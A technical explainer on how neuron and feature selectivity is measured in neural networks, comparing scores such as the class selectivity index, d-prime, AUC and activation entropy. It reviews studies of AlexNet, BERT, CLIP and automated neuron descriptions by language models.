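A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a neuron has one activation per token. To find neurons that specialise in a language, *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a score based on how often a neuron activates. One runs text in each language through the model and records the share of tokens for which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these rates by their sum gives a set of proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each language, and the score is their entropy:

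entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is 0 if a neuron activates in only one language and highest if it activates equally often in all of them, so low entropy means high selectivity. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses LAPE in this form.

We can apply the entropy score to the four invented units by treating the ten classes as ten languages. The noisy bus unit has rates of 50 per cent for one class and 5 per cent for each of the other nine, which gives an entropy of 2.50 bits out of a maximum of 3.32. The five-class unit has a lower entropy, 2.32 bits, so it counts as slightly more selective than the noisy bus unit. The class selectivity index puts these two units in the opposite order. The bus detector and the one-image unit both have an entropy of 0.

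That last tie is a practical problem, because a large model has many neurons that hardly ever activate. *Language-Specific Neurons* selects the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and counts a neuron as specific to a language only if its activation rate in that language is above a minimum. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), this minimum was the 95th percentile of all activation rates. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of minimum but selects the lowest 5 per cent. Under either rule, a "language-specific" neuron may be specific to two or more languages. The number of such neurons reported for a model also mostly reflects the percentage chosen.

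Entropy also leaves out how strongly a neuron activates. If a neuron outputs 10 for every French token and 0.1 for every other token, its activation rate is 100 per cent in all languages, so it gets the worst possible entropy score even though its class selectivity index would be close to 1.

### The four units side by side

The table treats each unit as a candidate bus unit and breaks ties at random. Lower sparseness and entropy values mean a unit is more selective. IoU is computed here over whole photographs instead of pixels. Depending on the row, the most selective or informative unit is the bus detector, the five-class unit or the one-image unit.

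| Score | Noisy bus unit | Five-class unit | Bus detector | One-image unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| d-prime | 1.17 | 1.58 | infinite | 0.04 |
| Top-60 precision | about 0.53 | about 0.20 | 1 | about 0.11 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| IoU | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.001 |
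| Mutual information (bits) | 0.095 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.0003 |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy of activation rates (bits) | 2.50 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

Real units disagree with themselves in the same way, as Gale and colleagues found in a well-known image classifier.

### Negative activations

The class selectivity index assumes that activations are never negative. This holds for units that replace negative totals with zero, but many networks use functions that allow negative activations. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1 for buses. If its mean for the other classes is −0.5, the index is 1.5 / 0.5, or 3, although its maximum should be 1. If the other mean is −1, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. If it is −1.5, the index is −5, although the unit still prefers buses.

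Neuroscientists run into the same difficulty. The orientation selectivity index measures how strongly a cell prefers one angle of a slit or grating. Some versions first subtract the cell's spontaneous firing, so a response below that baseline becomes negative, as *pyRMV* (2026) notes.

Leavitt and Morcos dealt with negative activations by subtracting the unit's minimum activation from all its activations, making the lowest zero. This restores the index's range of 0 to 1 but makes the score depend on the image with the lowest activation. If a unit's mean activation is 1 for buses and −1 for the rest, the index is 0.5 when its lowest activation is −2 and 0.1 when it is −10. I would use d-prime or AUC for such units, since neither depends on where zero is. Treves–Rolls sparseness does depend on it. A unit that outputs 1 for half of the photographs and −1 for the other half has a mean of zero,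 so it gets the same score as a unit that almost never activates.

An entropy score depends on what counts as active. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) counts a neuron in a Llama 3 language model as active when its activation function outputs a number above zero. The model then multiplies that number by a second one, which can be positive or negative, so two neurons with the same activation rate can pass on values of opposite sign.

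### Reducing a feature map to one number

Morcos and colleagues reduced each feature map to its average over all positions, while Carbonnelle took the maximum. This choice can change both the score and the class the unit appears to prefer.

Suppose a feature map with 14 by 14 positions outputs 10 at the four positions that contain a wheel in photographs of buses, and 0 elsewhere. In photographs of boats it outputs 0.3 everywhere, perhaps because of the water, and for the other eight classes it outputs 0. Averaging over the 196 positions gives 0.20 for buses and 0.3 for boats, so the unit is classified as a boat unit with an index of 0.86. Taking the maximum instead gives 10 for buses and 0.3 for boats, so the same unit is classified as a bus unit with an index of 0.99.

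Averaging favours things that fill the picture, such as water, sky or a texture, while taking the maximum favours small things but lets one stray response anywhere in the photograph raise the result. Averaging before the network replaces negative totals with zero allows negative totals at some positions to cancel positive ones elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos average afterwards. A paper that reports an index for feature maps should state whether it uses the average or the maximum and, if it averages, whether it does so before or after negative totals are replaced.

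### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unit's average much higher for one class than for the others? | Class selectivity index | Spread within a class, and how many images activate the unit; adding a constant changes it |
| How far apart are the class and the rest, relative to their spread? | d-prime | The shape of the distributions |
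| Does an image of the class usually activate the unit more than another image does? | AUC | How many false alarms there are when the class is rare |
| What do the most active images have in common? | Top-N precision, or the class index of Rafegas and colleagues | All the other images of the class |
| How well can one threshold separate the class from the rest? | Maximum informedness | How common the class is, so it needs precision beside it |
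| Does the unit rank the whole class above everything else? | Recall at perfect precision | Any partial preference below the first wrong image |
| How much does the activation tell us about the label? | Mutual information | Which classes the information is about |
| How few images activate the unit? | Treves–Rolls sparseness | What those images show |
| Is the feature map active where the object is? | IoU with labelled pixels | Concepts that nobody labelled |
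| In how few languages or other categories does the neuron activate? | Entropy of activation rates | How often it activates overall, and how strongly |

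## Checking a high score against hits and false alarms

A unit that detects butterflies should activate for butterflies and not for other things. A butterfly that activates the unit is a hit, one that doesn't is a miss, and anything else that activates it is a false alarm. A unit can get a high selectivity score even if it misses most butterflies or has far more false alarms than hits. Gale and colleagues found both problems in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that many interpretability researchers have studied.

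AlexNet sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset. It has five convolutional layers, two layers (fc6 and fc7) in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and an output layer (fc8) with one unit per class. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the trained network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 233 of the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look more selective than they are, because a picture that the network misclassifies as a butterfly is likely to cause a false alarm in a butterfly unit.

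In fc7, 1,487 units, about two-thirds of the sample, had a class selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 54 of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most belonged to one class.

An index of 0.9 means that the unit's average activation for its best class is 19 times its average for everything else. A unit can score this high for several classes, so a high index doesn't show that it responds strongly to only one. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) also calculated the index for each unit's second-best class. In fc7, the average was 0.85 for the best class and 0.83 for the second. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the hundred photographs that activated it most was orangutans, with 14.

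### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6 at first seems to be a clear object detector. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so its precision was 0.98, above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required of an object detector. Its class selectivity index was 0.92.

But the 721,536 photographs included 1,241 Monarchs, and 59 is only about 5 per cent of them. The others were spread over the unit's whole range of activations, from 0 to 95, with an average of 39. The activation was exactly zero for 72 Monarchs, or 5.8 per cent. Gale and colleagues printed some of these photographs, and the butterflies are easy to recognise.

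Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. If any activation above zero counts, the unit detects 94 per cent of the Monarch butterflies. But it also activates for more than 120,000 photographs of other things, so its precision falls from 98 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Misses are easy to overlook when people judge a unit by the inputs that activate it most. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to respond. Human raters confirmed that the texts these features missed resembled the original ones.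 Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew.

No hidden unit in AlexNet came close to responding more strongly to every image of one class than to all other images. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, again for Monarchs. At least one photograph of another class activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch photographs did. Gale and colleagues argued that the term "object detector" suggests a higher level of selectivity than this.

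Their 2019 results show how strict that standard is. In the output layer, the goldfinch unit had a recall at perfect precision of only 8.4 per cent, and it was one of the best in its layer. Yet it had been trained to respond to goldfinches, and the network classified every goldfinch in the sample correctly. The network picks the highest of its thousand output units, so a photograph of another bird can activate the goldfinch unit strongly without causing an error, as long as it activates the right unit more. After the last step, which turns the outputs into probabilities, the goldfinch unit's score rises to 95.2 per cent.

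A recall of 8 per cent at perfect precision therefore doesn't show that a unit is useless for recognising its class. Gale and colleagues themselves called the score too narrow in 2019, because almost all goldfinch photographs activated the output unit more than most other photographs did.

### Why rare classes produce so many false alarms

In their 2020 paper, Gale and colleagues counted false alarms at the threshold that gave each unit its maximum informedness. The best unit, again for Monarchs, had an informedness of 0.91, yet they reported that over 99 per cent of the photographs above its threshold were not Monarchs. For every unit in the study, false alarms made up at least 96 per cent of the photographs above the threshold.

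The number they call the "false alarm rate" in the results is one minus precision, the share of the unit's firings that are wrong. The term usually means the share of photographs outside the class that lie above the threshold, which is how their own methods section defines it. For the best unit, the usual false alarm rate is at most 9 per cent, because informedness equals recall minus this rate and recall can't exceed 1. The number in the results is so much larger because only one photograph in 581 shows a Monarch.

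The share of wrong firings follows from the recall, the specificity and the size of the class. With n photographs of the class among N in total,

share wrong = (1 − specificity)(N − n) / [ (1 − specificity)(N − n) + recall × n ]

A hypothetical unit fires for 95 per cent of the Monarchs and stays below its threshold for 95 per cent of the other photographs. It would have 1,179 hits and, because there are 720,295 other photographs, about 36,015 false alarms. About 97 per cent of its firings would therefore be wrong. On equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, only 5 per cent would be wrong. To be right half the time on the full set with the same recall, the unit would need a specificity of about 99.8 per cent.

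The formula also shows that the published figure of over 99 per cent is slightly too high. A unit with an informedness of 0.91 can have at most about 65,000 false alarms. With that many, it would have 1,241 hits, so at most about 98 per cent of its firings could be wrong.

How much this matters depends on how the unit is used. An observer who announced a Monarch whenever the invented unit fired would be wrong 97 per cent of the time. But a network can combine units. Suppose three such units made their errors independently, and the next layer responded only when all three fired. It would respond to 1,064 of the Monarchs and only about 90 other photographs, so 92 per cent of its responses would be right. The gain would be smaller with real units, because units in one layer share inputs and their errors tend to coincide. Still, a unit that would fail as a grandmother cell can be a useful part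 of a distributed representation.

The threshold that maximises informedness can also be far too low for someone who wants to find Monarchs and little else. Gale and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably call a unit an object detector if, at some threshold, its hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. Neither of their main measures tests this directly. Recall at perfect or 95 per cent precision uses a very high threshold, and the share of wrong firings at maximum informedness uses a low one. A unit could do badly on both and still meet the standard at a threshold between them.

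To find out, one can calculate precision and recall at every threshold and plot one against the other. The F1 score combines the two at a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For unit 1199, F1 is 0.09 when the threshold admits only the top 60 photographs and about 0.02 when it admits everything above zero. The first threshold would look excellent if judged only by precision, as would the second if judged only by recall.

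Oikarinen and colleagues give a more general reason to prefer scores that combine precision and recall. Besides deleting half of a neuron's correct labels, they doubled the number of inputs with the label by wrongly adding it to random others, and checked whether the score fell. Precision, as defined here, never fell, because extra labels cannot reduce the share of active inputs that carry the label. Informedness, which they tested in a rescaled form, almost always fell when labels were added, but fell for only 64 per cent of neurons when half were deleted. The five scores that passed both tests were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve.

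They then tested the scores on neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, while precision on the most active inputs was among the worst.

### A detector of something else

Unit 1199's false alarms may also be correct responses to some feature that Monarchs often have, such as a pattern on the wings. A moth with the same pattern would count as a false alarm for "Monarch" even though the unit had correctly detected the pattern. A Monarch with folded wings might count as a miss only because the pattern was hidden.

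Gale and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the unit responds to unknown features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other classes, and that such features are weakly correlated with the class. They also acknowledge that removing the most selective units tends to damage recognition of the corresponding classes most. They object to the name "object detector".

This reply answers the charge that the unit is useless, but it gives up the original label. "Responds to something common in Monarchs" is a much weaker claim than "detects Monarchs", and it is hard to test until someone specifies the feature. The new label then needs the same check. If the proposed feature is orange patches with black edges, someone has to label photographs for such patches, including photographs the unit did not respond to, and count hits and false alarms again.

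Gale and colleagues also examined three units in newer networks that had scored highest as bus detectors under Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method of comparing feature maps with labelled pixels. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but the units' precision on ImageNet photographs was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if the unit responded to the bus. This might explain some of the gap between the two methods. It seems unlikely to explain a precision of zero, because a good bus detector should also respond strongly to photographs in which the bus is the main subject.

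### What people saw in synthesised images

Researchers can look for a unit's feature without class labels by synthesising images that activate it as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues used an image generator for this, because changing pixels freely tends to produce noise that people cannot interpret. They made a hundred images for each of 3,299 units and showed them in grids to 333 people. Five or six people saw each grid and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

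| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of raters said yes | Of these, named object matched the class of the most active photograph | Of these, named object matched the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The images, the photographs and the selectivity index nearly always indicated the same class in the output layer, but usually not in the hidden layers. For one feature map in conv5, every rater saw an object, and the most common answer was dogs. The photograph that activated the map most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the map's class selectivity index was highest for monitors.

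The numbers for conv5 are rough, since 4.3 per cent of 256 feature maps is only eleven. The raters had also practised answering no to grids that shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded perfectly to stripes would count as uninterpretable. The low percentages are evidence against whole-object detectors in the hidden layers, but they provide little evidence about detectors of simpler features.

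A confusing image also doesn't prove that a unit is unselective. All the raters agreed that the images for one output unit showed no familiar object, but the unit was trained to identify toy shops.

### Comparing face scores with damage to the network

Hits and false alarms describe how well an observer could use a unit, but not whether a high score identifies the units that the network itself uses. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared the units that scored high for faces with the units that the network used for faces. Their network was a version of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, trained both to recognise individual people and to categorise objects. Earlier work had found that some of its feature maps mattered mainly for faces.

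They applied four scores from brain research:

- The face selectivity index compares the average response to faces with the average response to other things. They counted a unit as face-selective above 0.3, or roughly when its response to faces was twice as strong.
- For d-prime, the cut-off was 0.65.
- A Wilcoxon rank-sum test checks whether faces tend to rank higher than other images.
- A set of t-tests compares faces with each other category in turn, and the unit has to pass all of them.

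The scores disagreed even about how common face-selective units are. When Lado and Dobs scored each position in a feature map separately, up to 20 per cent of units were face-selective by the face selectivity index, and at most 3 per cent by the other three scores. When they reduced each feature map to one number, d-prime gave the highest share, up to 35 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs. An index above 0.3 requires a difference of a certain size, whereas a significance test checks for any difference at all, and its result depends partly on the number of images.

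Comparing the scores with how the network uses its feature maps avoids the cut-offs, because the comparison relies on rankings. The lesion ranking comes from removing feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In the earlier work, according to Medical Xpress (2022), the researchers removed one map at a time and ranked the maps by how much worse the network did on faces without them. Lado and Dobs correlated each score with this ranking. The face selectivity index came closest, with a correlation of −0.29.

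The map whose removal does the most damage has rank 1, so a negative correlation means that maps with higher scores tend to be more important. Perfect agreement would be −1. A correlation of −0.29 means that the score accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the lesion ranks.

One possible reason is that the scores measure how well a feature map detects faces, while the task is to tell people apart. A map that responds equally to every face gets an excellent face score but cannot help tell one person from another. A map that responds to a particular kind of eyebrow may help a lot, even though it responds to fewer faces. Other maps may also have compensated for the loss of a single map.

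In a second comparison, Lado and Dobs took the 96 feature maps chosen by each of the four scores and trained a simple classifier to identify a hundred people from the maps' activations. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets. They concluded that the scores capture similar amounts of task-relevant information. But the sets may have overlapped heavily, or almost any 96 maps from that layer may contain enough information to identify the people. Comparing the sets with 96 randomly chosen maps would help separate these possibilities.

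The two results are compatible, whatever the explanation. An observer with 96 feature maps can read identity from them about equally well whichever score is used to select them, but none of the four scores predicts well which single map's removal would most harm the network's performance.

### When every score is close to 1

Selectivity scores can also fail to distinguish between the units of interest. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten neurons in a late layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text. Each neuron was a feature map, and their labels included fire, sailboats, Arabic writing and Donald Trump. All ten had selectivity scores of 0.999 or 1.000.

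The formula causes part of this ceiling. Bocini calculated a version of d-prime and converted it into an AUC, assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. A d-prime of 4 becomes 0.998 and a d-prime of 5 becomes 0.9998. Rounded to three decimals, neurons with d-primes of 5 and 10 would both appear as 1.000, although the second separates its concept twice as widely. Reporting d-prime would have kept the differences.

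Bocini instead added three other measurements, each between 0 and 1, and averaged all four with equal weights:

- Causal impact is how far the model's final description of a picture, a list of 640 numbers, moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- Robustness is how well the neuron's average activation survives noise, shuffled image patches and small adversarial changes, counting only pictures that people could still recognise.
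- Human consistency is the share of strongly activating pictures in which people named the concept. These included synthetic pictures made to excite the neuron.

The composite score ranged from 0.36 for the puppy neuron to 0.62 for the fire neuron. The puppy neuron had a selectivity of 1.000 but a robustness of only 0.04, so altering the pictures changed its average activation drastically. The synthetic pictures activated the Trump neuron more than any photograph did, but nobody recognised Trump in them.

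These separate measurements are more informative than their average. Averaging a constant with almost anything that varies widens the spread, even if the other numbers are random, so the composite's wider spread is not in itself an advantage over selectivity, though Bocini counts it as one. A better test is whether the composite predicts something outside itself. With the human part removed, its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.33. With only ten neurons, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.35).

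The human score also depends partly on the pictures and on how people name them. Apart from the synthetic images, it uses only pictures already known to show the concept, and it is based on whether people typed the concept's name. The "Australia" neuron scored 0.33, but many people might type "beach" or "desert" for a picture of Australia, whatever the neuron does. The results are also inconsistent for the Arabic neuron, which has zero causality according to the caption but 0.207 in the table, the fourth-highest value of the ten.

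Bocini acknowledges that the study covers one model, one layer and ten neurons chosen for high selectivity. Because selectivity hardly varies among these neurons, we cannot learn from them whether it predicts causal impact, robustness or human recognition. That would take a sample of the layer's 2,560 neurons that includes unselective ones.

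## Choosing the inputs and testing the label on new ones

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of neurons, because a selectivity score applies only to one set of inputs sorted into one set of concepts. Changing either set can reverse the conclusion about whether a neuron is selective.

A hypothetical unit outputs 10 for every photograph of a cat or a dog and 0 for everything else. We test it on a hundred photographs each of cats, dogs, sparrows and trout. With species as the classes, the highest class mean is 10 and the mean over the other three is 3.33, so the class selectivity index is 0.5 and the unit looks mixed. If we sort the same photographs into mammals and other animals, the index is 1.

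If we add a hundred photographs each of horses, cows and whales, none of which activate the unit, the index for species rises to 0.71 because the extra zeros lower the mean over the other classes. The index for mammals stays at 1, although three in five mammals now do not activate the unit. "Mammal" seemed like a good name only because the first test set contained no other mammals.

### One neuron with three meanings

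The usual way to label a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most and name what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each number as one neuron's activation. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

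In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A label based on only one of these collections would have been convincing but would have failed on the other two.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top sentences or random ones. The two annotators for each set both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. A neuron's pattern changed with the collection, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Patterns were about as common in top sentences for random directions (random weighted combinations of neurons),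 appearing in 27 of 33 sets. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from by its position in that space. Within each region, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in a given direction are often neighbours and resemble each other even if the direction means nothing. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one finding 1.6 patterns per set on average and another fewer than 0.6.

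Merging the collections would not have solved the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection with its ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the top ten from the merged pair would all have come from one collection, hiding the neuron's second meaning.

Some neurons had a meaning that held in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any one collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9 per cent showed it in all four. By chance, about 1.7 per cent would show it in one collection and almost none in all four. These stable trends were visible only across the whole range of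 activations.

The study covers one model and mainly its last layer, so the numbers may not hold for other networks. Still, it takes little work to test the labels by repeating the labelling on a second collection of inputs.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can fail even on a single dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues use an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates for the two dogs and the cat. With precision and recall defined as in the earlier sections, four candidate labels score as follows:

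| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, precision won't show that the label "animal" is too broad. Recall would show this, but it won't show that "dog" is too narrow. Someone who looks only at the top inputs can judge only precision, so they can't rule out "animal".

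Many familiar failures are one of these two errors. The label "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and "dog" is too narrow for one that responds to both dogs and buses. Most people would call the dog-and-bus neuron polysemantic but not a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, partly because English has the word "pet". Researchers have no agreed way to decide which combinations count as one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* acknowledges this and instead asks a language model, GPT-5.4, whether a neuron's top twenty images show a single coherent feature. That may be good enough for comparing large groups of neurons, which is the paper's purpose, but it is weak evidence about any one neuron because it leaves out every image below the top twenty.

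### Descriptions written by a language model

Labelling by hand is hopeless for large models. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the most extensive open set of sparse autoencoders, for two fairly small models, would need tens of millions of descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

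1. Run many pieces of text through the model under study, here GPT-2 XL, and record the neuron's activation at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some other text without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

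A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations. Correlation is a substitute for a test that takes more compute, in which one replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. Predictions from a good description should change the output much less than fixing the neuron at its average activation would.

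The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and larger models. More capable models wrote higher-scoring descriptions, so a current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did.

Even a well-written description has to be tested on suitable excerpts. Most neurons activate rarely, so random text contains almost no activations to predict. The team therefore also scored descriptions on a "top-and-random" mixture, made up of half excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and half random ones. This mixture gave higher scores but has a serious gap.

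*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a made-up neuron that activates only for "2000" but is described as activating for "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on the five excerpts that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", which fits the description, so the error would only show up if a random excerpt contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 99.5 per cent chance that none of the five random ones will, and the wrong description will get a perfect score.

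Oikarinen and colleagues measured the same weakness on real neurons. In their test with wrongly added labels, correlation fell, as it should, for 99.9 per cent of neurons on a representative sample but for only 60 per cent on a top-and-random sample.

### Testing a description for both kinds of error

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Catching both errors requires testing some inputs selected because they fit the description and others selected because they activate the unit.

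Huang and colleagues built both sets for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They built the first set by using GPT-3.5 to list twenty words or phrases that fitted the description and to put each into a sentence. They built the second by searching a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, then using GPT-3.5 to judge whether each fitted the description. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand.

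Only 64 per cent of the fitting words activated the neuron, and only half of the activating tokens fitted the description. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a high score did not indicate that a description would do well on this test.

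This test is stricter than the claim Bills and colleagues made. They said that a score above 0.8 meant the description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A low threshold produces many false alarms, as it did for AlexNet's Monarch unit, so some of the misfits may be weak activations that the description wasn't meant to cover. But the low threshold doesn't explain why a neuron would fail to activate on an input that fits its description. A neuron for days of the week should activate at least a little on "Thursday".

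Vague wording is part of the trouble. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether the neuron should activate for mozzarella or lasagne. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves open whether activation on a question mark counts as a hit or a false alarm. Researchers have to settle such cases before looking at the activations, because otherwise almost any result can fit the description.

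Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions pick out neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect, though it took hundreds of them. The failure therefore seems to be due more to the descriptions than to measuring activations.

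### Later tests, and one label that held up

Later tests changed the mixture of inputs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, gives a language model a description of a feature and fourteen passages: two that activate the feature most, two sampled with a probability that increases with activation, and ten random ones. The model predicts which passages activate the feature and is scored on accuracy. Fewer of the passages are top-activating ones, but the random passages are still easy to reject. If none of the ten activate the feature, a model that always answers "no" is right 71 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 80 per cent is only about nine points better.

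A low score can also result from a badly written description of a coherent feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore proposes skipping the description. In one of its two methods, intruder detection, a rater sees several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to spot the odd one out. Success shows that the activating passages have something in common, but not what it is or whether other passages with the same property would activate the feature.

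Another approach is to make new inputs. MAIA, an automated system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, can generate pictures, edit them and run further experiments based on the results. To evaluate its labels, the researchers had a language model write seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated pictures, then compared the average activations. This catches a label that is simply wrong, but it can miss one that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets and the label is "dog", the generated dogs will activate it and the unrelated pictures won't, so the label will pass without anyone having tried a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues raise a related problem with tests that compare generated pictures against an existing dataset, where some pictures may show the concept without carrying the label.

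A demanding test uses new inputs that closely resemble the concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* ran a good one on two neurons from the language model Pythia-6.9B that both activated on JavaScript code. One was a "Rosetta neuron", meaning that a separately trained model had a neuron with matching activations, and the other was not. The paper took a different collection of code in several programming languages, ranked its functions by each neuron's activation, and selected functions from the top until they had as much text as all the JavaScript in the collection.

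The Rosetta neuron's selection matched the real JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. The other neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. It seems to respond to web programming more broadly, and to languages that look like JavaScript. The original text had not separated the two neurons, but a collection full of near misses did. A narrow label can evidently fit a single neuron, though this was one hand-picked case.

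### Scores that need no labels

Some researchers try to measure whether a unit is monosemantic without naming the concept it responds to, by checking whether the inputs that activate it resemble each other. Pach and colleagues introduced one such measure, the MonoSemanticity score, in 2025. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. The score is a weighted average of the cosine similarity between the lists for images that activate the unit. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

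The result depends heavily on the encoder used to compare the images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between images in general was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP. A unit whose images have an average similarity of 0.5 would be far above average with DINOv3 but about average with CLIP. MonoSemanticity scores for the same units also rose from DINOv3 to BLIP2 to CLIP.

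Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky score, which needs no encoder. A sparse autoencoder already describes each image by the set of features it activates. They count a feature as active if it exceeds its own average on the training data, and compare two images with active sets A and B by

similarity = shared features / (shared features + features only in A + features only in B)

Two images with ten active features each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4 / (4 + 6 + 6), or 0.25. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to a thousand random pairs of images that activate it. The idea is that images activating a "bird wings" feature should also share features for beaks and feathers.

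They compared the two scores on 54 sparse autoencoders, eighteen for each of the three models. With DINOv3, where the encoder distorts the MonoSemanticity score least, the correlation between the scores was above 0.75 for sixteen of the eighteen. With CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

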